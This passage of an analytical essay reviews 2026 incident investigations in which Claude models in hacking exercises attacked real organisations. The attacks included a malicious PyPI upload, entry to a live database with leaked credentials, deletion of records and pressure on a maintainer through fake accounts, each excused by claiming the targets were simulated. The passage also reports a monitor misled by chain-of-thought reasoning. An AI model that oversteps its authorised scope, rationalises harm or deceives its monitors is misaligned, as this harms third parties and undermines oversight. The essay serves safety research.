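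Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of training records for episodes in which the company's model Claude Mythos 5 did something reckless or dishonest and excused it on the grounds that the website or program was only a mock-up. These made up about 0.025% of training episodes and occurred mostly in tasks where the model operates a computer through its screen. Some of those tasks had a fault that made the intended solution unavailable. In one episode, the model decided to buy a ticket with a colleague's credit card because it believed, correctly, that it was in a sandbox, an isolated test environment. Anthropic suspects that such training may bias a model towards assuming it is in a simulation whenever it is unsure.

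A strong initial suspicion of being in a simulation can be rational. Suppose 99% of the settings a model has met were simulated, so it starts with odds of 99 to 1 in favour of a simulation. Each independent sign that is twice as likely on the real internet as in a simulation halves those odds. After seven such signs, the odds are 99 to 128, and the real world is slightly more likely. After 14, the probability of a simulation is below 1%. A model can keep its initial suspicion only if it decides that a good simulation would have been just as likely to produce each sign.

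### Four incidents in Anthropic's tests

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained access to the systems of three real organisations during capture-the-flag exercises. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that two of the organisations had not noticed. Anthropic had searched about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model wrote and did), and found a fourth incident in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as serious.

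The same outside partner had built all the exercises. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. The instructions also did not list which systems the model was allowed to attack. The models ran without the filters that normally block hacking. Each run took 10 to 34 hours of active work.

| Model | What led it outside the exercise | What it wrote about its targets | How the run ended |
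|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | It chose a plan that needed a public software library | They were simulated | Time ran out while it was preparing another attack |
| An internal research model | Its target machine shut down | They were part of a replica of the internet; later, one was a real company | It recognised the company and stopped attacking it |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It could not find the flag on its assigned target | They belonged to a real company that was part of the exercise | The company's system stopped responding |
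| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | It cut off its own target by mistake | They were part of the exercise | It used up its token budget |

### How Mythos 5 explained the evidence away

Mythos 5 reached the internet at action 30 of 1,881. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed, so that somebody in the fictional company would install it. Instead, fifteen outside machines installed it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security firms that check new packages. One machine leaked its access credentials, and the model used them to enter that firm's live database. PyPI removed the package within an hour.

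Early on, at action 81, the model correctly noted that something it had encountered looked like the real internet. At action 82, it wrote that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be unacceptable, then that it was fairly confident the internet was simulated. When the security firms' machines later installed the package, the model took the machines for scripted characters in the exercise.

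Anthropic investigated this in five ways:

- It read the model's chain of thought.
- It showed the results of the model's actions, one at a time, to separate copies of the model.
- It paused the transcript and asked the model questions.
- It edited the transcript and reran the model from that point.
- It used interpretability tools, which try to describe a model's internal activity in words.

In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 clearly labelled a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, about 1% of its actions. It treated 72% of the results as part of the simulation and ignored whether the other 27% were real. The separate copies judged 79% of the same results likely to come from real systems.

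This comparison is not entirely fair. The copies had to answer a direct question, while the original model was busy with a task. The copies also had not read the instruction that there was no internet access, which gives any reader a reason to expect a simulation. That instruction can justify a higher starting probability of a simulation, but not treating evidence for a real internet as evidence against one.

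The model's answers also changed as it became more committed to its plan. Shortly after it chose the plan, about 88% of its answers acknowledged that its actions might affect real systems. By action 250 only about 15% did, and around the time it published the package almost none did. It admitted possible harm in 27% of its answers when Anthropic presented the question as a private note that no operator would read, and in 13% otherwise.

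When the model admitted some chance of real harm, Anthropic asked why it was continuing. The model withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%. In one exchange, it gave a 5% probability that its target was real, then called this figure a lazy hedge and lowered it to 2% or less. A 5% probability is enough to justify holding back if the harm to a real target would be more than 19 times the benefit in a simulation.

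### Why Anthropic withdrew its first reading

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures. The models had regularly called the internet a simulation, so Anthropic concluded that they attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the exercise. In September it withdrew this explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what a model believed from what the model wrote.

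Anthropic tested whether Mythos 5 had attacked only because it believed it was in a simulation. Just before the model committed to its plan, Anthropic added evidence that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which the model wrote that its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real library or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless".

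A more explicit message did change the model's behavior. When the output included a statement that the machine was live on the public internet and not a replica, the model never uploaded the package by its original route. In 22% of these reruns, though, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package. The model's view of whether its environment was real therefore had some influence on its actions, but mainly when the evidence was unambiguous.

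The interpretability results are weaker. Mythos 5 explicitly called the environment simulated in 234 of its actions. For 44 of these, one tool's description of the model's internal activity included a sign that something was real. The tool's descriptions can contain fabrications, and Anthropic does not treat them as decisive.

Anthropic now attributes the incidents to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence selectively to justify its actions, and to recklessness, a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could do harm. It found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading. The model's contradictory answers cannot all be honest reports of one belief, but the model may have had no settled belief to report. Anthropic's researchers sometimes disagreed about what it means for a model to believe something.

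The biased reasoning also misled a monitor, a second model that Anthropic uses to review transcripts for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged about 1% of the actions when it could read Mythos 5's chain of thought, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the chain of thought.

### A model that tested whether the internet was real

The internal research model, which is roughly as capable as Mythos 5, is the closest of the four to the agent Turchin imagined. It worked on its assigned target machine until the exercise automatically shut the machine down after 24 hours. While looking for the machine, it reached the public internet and stopped to work out whether what it had found was real.

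The model wrote about 50,000 tokens on this question and ran a series of tests. Some results, such as genuine security certificates, suggested that the internet was real. But a well-known public file store was missing and some replies arrived implausibly fast, which seemed to suggest that it was fake. The model concluded that it was in a sealed replica of the whole internet.

The model therefore concluded, confidently but wrongly, that it was in a simulation. It had counted 31% of the evidence as signs of a real internet and 38% as signs of a simulation, and had found most of the rest ambiguous. A separate copy of the model counted 66% of the same evidence as signs of a real internet. When Anthropic reran the deliberation, the model decided it was in a simulation 75% of the time.

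The model then mistook neighbouring machines for other contestants' targets. It tried to break into several and got into one. About 600 actions after its deliberation, it recognised the name of a real company, declared the company out of scope and stopped the attack.

This was probably lucky. In reruns from the moment of recognition, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each stretch of ten actions, it would stop within a hundred actions about 43% of the time. But if it repeated the same reasoning in each stretch, it might never stop. Anthropic does not know which is closer to the truth.

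Whether this model took its environment to be real strongly affected what it did. When Anthropic began the model's reasoning with a statement that the environment was real, the model backed off in every rerun. It backed off in 14% of reruns after a neutral opening and in none after a statement that the environment was simulated. When the model saw only unambiguous evidence of a real internet, it left the real targets alone, but it always started looking for simulated ones instead of giving up the task.

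It was also more open about its bias than Mythos 5. When Anthropic pointed out that it had accepted signs of a simulation and explained away signs of reality, it admitted at least part of this in every answer. In 28% of the answers it also concluded that its environment was real.

### A model that accepted that its target was real

In an exercise involving a fictional company, Claude Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions without finding the flag, then discovered a real company with a nearly identical name. It noted that the website and its users were real but still downloaded user data and deleted records. In all four runs of this exercise, the agent mistook the same company for the target.

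The model assumed that the company was part of the exercise because the names matched and it could reach the website from its workstation. When Anthropic asked whether the company was real, the model answered yes 89% of the time. When asked whether it had authorisation to access the system, it answered yes 75% of the time. But when Anthropic then asked who had given that authorisation and whether it covered a real company's system, the model answered every time that it did not have permission.

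Forbidding access changed Opus 4.7's behavior much more than adding evidence that the company was real. With the extra evidence, the model acted against the company in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% without it. A notice in the company's system that forbade access reduced the rate to about 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model only read pages or data. A note from the operator that forbade access reduced the rate to zero.

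### Rerunning the exercise in a simulation

To compare more models, Anthropic built simulated exercises in which the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. It counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as breaking into an outsider's system or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of 150 runs. The newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs.

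In every harmful run, the model treated at least part of its environment as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted that the computers and networks were real but took the people it met for bots or actors. The newer models concluded less often that they were in a simulation, and they were less likely to take severe actions when they did reach that conclusion.

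These models were in a simulation, so concluding that they were is not by itself a sign of bias. The program that ran the exercises was trying to provoke harmful behaviour, so the rates do not predict behaviour in ordinary use. They are better evidence that Mythos 5 differs from the newer models than of how often any of them would attack a real system.

Anthropic did not find a single cause for the difference, but it identified training as a likely contributor. It had prepared deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It left these tasks out when training the final version of Mythos 5, partly because of weak evidence that they made the model lazy. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher scores mean more biased reasoning, the final version averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8. Anthropic now considers leaving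 them out a mistake.

### The British incident

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, discovered a similar incident in the same month. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and had not specifically told them to leave outsiders alone. In 10 of the runs, it found 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

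In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model had written that GitHub, which hosts the project, was more likely to be real. Even so, the model appears to have taken the developers for part of the exercise.

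In August, the institute could not say how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues returned to this question in October in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). During a long run, a model periodically replaces the record of its earlier work with a summary. Järviniemi and colleagues took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added as many as 16 clarifications to it. Some stated that the maintainer was outside the authorised targets, that nothing linked the project to the exercise, and that an attack would affect real people. They then either let the model continue with simulated tools or asked it about the situation.

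With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in every observed run, even with all 16 clarifications. When the summary also contained a section instructing it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Most of the other models in the main comparison also attacked in situations where they themselves said real people would suffer. The size of this gap between answers and actions depended on the question. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of it in just three models, all from Anthropic.

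They also collected 15 kinds of invalid argument from the models' answers about the maintainer, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. In the most common one, models saw a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although many human programmers keep such a file. In another, models reasoned that the exercise had to be solvable, so its designers must have provided this target. They were assuming that attacking the project was part of the intended solution. Turchin warned about a similar danger, that an AI might act on guesses about what the owners of a simulation want.

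Mythos 5 called the maintainer simulated more often as its attack went on, and new evidence does not seem to explain this. Järviniemi and colleagues had another model review what Mythos 5 had observed in 25 runs. The reviewing model judged that the observations counted against a link between the maintainer and the exercise in 18 runs and supported a link in only one.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines the same events. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's reruns from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

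Each rerun started a model partway through a plan it had already begun, which may make it more likely to continue. To find out whether the behaviour was more general, Järviniemi and colleagues also tested eight models in 100 new simulated scenarios that began with a record of failed attempts to solve the exercise. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

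| Model | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not complete an attack, the main reason they gave was practical obstacles, so a low rate of completed attacks does not always reflect restraint.

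### Suspecting a simulation and suspecting a test

A model that thinks its surroundings are artificial may conclude that nobody can get hurt, or that somebody is testing how it behaves. In these studies, models that treated the people around them as unreal used this to justify attacks, while models that suspected such a test generally did not attack.

In the 100 scenarios, Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as intended. The newer Claude models did so much more often and rarely or never attacked. Järviniemi and colleagues cannot tell whether these models have become safer or only better at recognising such tests. GPT-6 Astra's behaviour is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of its runs it correctly stated that its tool results were fabricated.

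An experimenter can separate these explanations by changing the agent's suspicion. Anthropic tried this with an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, by suppressing internal activity associated with being in a test. The model then misbehaved more often in some of the tests, which suggests that part of its good behaviour depended on suspecting that it was being tested.

Nelson and Turchin hoped that a dangerous AI would behave well if it doubted that its world was real, in case someone was watching. These results support that hope only for a model that expects the people running the simulation to care how it behaves. A model that thinks the simulation is a game whose rules permit an attack has no such reason to hold back.

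Google's November 2025 safety report on Gemini 3 Pro describes a more emotional reaction. When a situation seemed contradictory or impossible, the model sometimes expressed frustration, in some cases along with the thought that its environment might be unrealistic. In one run, it wrote that its trust in reality was fading. Of all these reactions, this sounds the most like the breakdown Turchin predicted, but as with the other models' stalls, the trouble started with a task that did not seem to work.

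Models sometimes call real tasks simulations, so developers cannot dismiss bad behaviour in a test just because the model called the test a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that reasoning about being in a simulation appeared in 0.76% of the company's internal use of a model. They recommend treating harmful behaviour as important evidence even when the model has stated that nothing around it is real.

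### What made the agents stop

Doubt about reality mostly helped these agents keep going, whereas Turchin's landmines are supposed to halt an agent. Anthropic describes no run in which a model got stuck on the question of whether its world was real. The research model's long deliberation took up only about 30 of its 1,329 actions. Concluding that the world was simulated let a model continue its task, and Mythos 5 and the research model kept returning to that conclusion.

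Reminders about the task were more effective than evidence about the world, but their effect faded quickly. Anthropic reran Mythos 5 with an inserted message telling it to deal only with the systems named in its task. Without the message, the model never stopped. It stopped in 90% of reruns when the message came immediately before its next action, in 55% when one turn of its own work came in between, and in 40% when three turns did.

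It also helped when Anthropic changed the research model's instructions to let it end the task without penalty if a fault in its environment had made the task impossible. The model then gave up within four turns in every rerun that started from the point where its target machine disappeared, and within ten turns in 40% of reruns that started from the point where it was considering whether the internet was real.

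The early version of Opus 4.6 had such an exit, but a configuration error kept it from working. The model had accidentally made its target unreachable, recognised that it could no longer solve the task and entered the command to abort, which had no effect. It tried to abort seven more times during the run. Between attempts, it looked for other machines and broke into one that belonged to an outsider.
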